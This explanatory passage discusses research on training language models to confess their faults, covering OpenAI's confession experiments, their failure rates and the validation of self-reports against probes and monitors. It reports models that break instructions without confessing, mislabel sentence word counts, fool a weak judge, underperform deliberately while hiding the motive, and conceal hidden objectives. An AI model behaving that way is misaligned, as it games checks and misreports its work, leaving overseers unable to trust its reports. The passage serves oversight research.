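In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI tested a way to reward honesty separately from performance. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model grades only the confession's honesty, and this grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault doesn't lower that reward.

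In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were wrong, and it admitted in its confession that it had not met the request. When the researchers trained against a weak judge that was easy to fool in this way, the answers became less accurate, but the confessions became more honest.

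Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all responses, not only of those that broke an instruction. If so, the model would have confessed in about 89% of the cases where it misbehaved if it misbehaved in 40% of all cases, but in only 56% of them if it misbehaved in 10%.

Nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't recognised. We would expect this if the training made the model more willing to report faults but no better at detecting them. The model would also fail to confess a silent miscalculation that it didn't notice.

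In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. A model that cheated on a test can easily show how it did so. The argument is weaker when a confession reports no problem, because checking that claim can take as much work as checking the answer.

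Training mainly changed the confessions that followed bad behaviour, making the model more likely to report that it had failed an objective. An exception was a test for deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. An audit would need to know that motive.

Similar training may make models more open about other matters. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and found that the models became more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned.

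Confessions also worked when GPT-5 had answered without a chain of thought. But many of the faults in these tests, such as wrong word counts, are visible in the answer, so the model could find them by rereading it, without drawing on its silent computation. The model can also use the activations from its original answer while it confesses, which Barak and colleagues suggest might give it an advantage over an outside monitor. They hadn't yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about another model's.

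### Combining reports with other evidence

A weak report can still be useful if it catches errors that other checks miss. Suppose Gemma's verdict catches 32% of errors and a second check catches 50%. If they miss errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.68 × 0.50, or 66%. If the second check already catches every error that Gemma does, adding Gemma's verdict gains nothing. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that combining a probe with a language-model monitor worked better than using either alone, except with the most compute-intensive monitor. OpenAI presents confessions as one of several layers of oversight.

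Overseers can easily mistake a model's reports for independent evidence, which is a reason to validate the reports before relying on them. If a model's confidence, a probe and a second model all respond to how hard a question looks, their agreement is weak evidence of whether a particular computation went wrong. Unvalidated reports can also do harm if people assume that an unflagged answer is safe.

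The validation a model's self-reports need depends on how overseers use them. If overseers use the model's flags to route answers, they can check the flags against an answer key on questions like the ones the model will face, without looking inside the model. If they use the reports to audit its hidden steps, they need internal evidence of those steps. To validate reports of internal trouble, they need trials in which they deliberately alter the model's computation and sham trials in which they don't.

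Internal evidence can mislead too, so a disagreement between a report and a probe doesn't prove the report wrong. Further training can change both, as Bottman and Oblomkov's shifted cutoff shows, so developers would need to repeat the validation after each round of training, using mistakes and alterations the model didn't encounter in that round.
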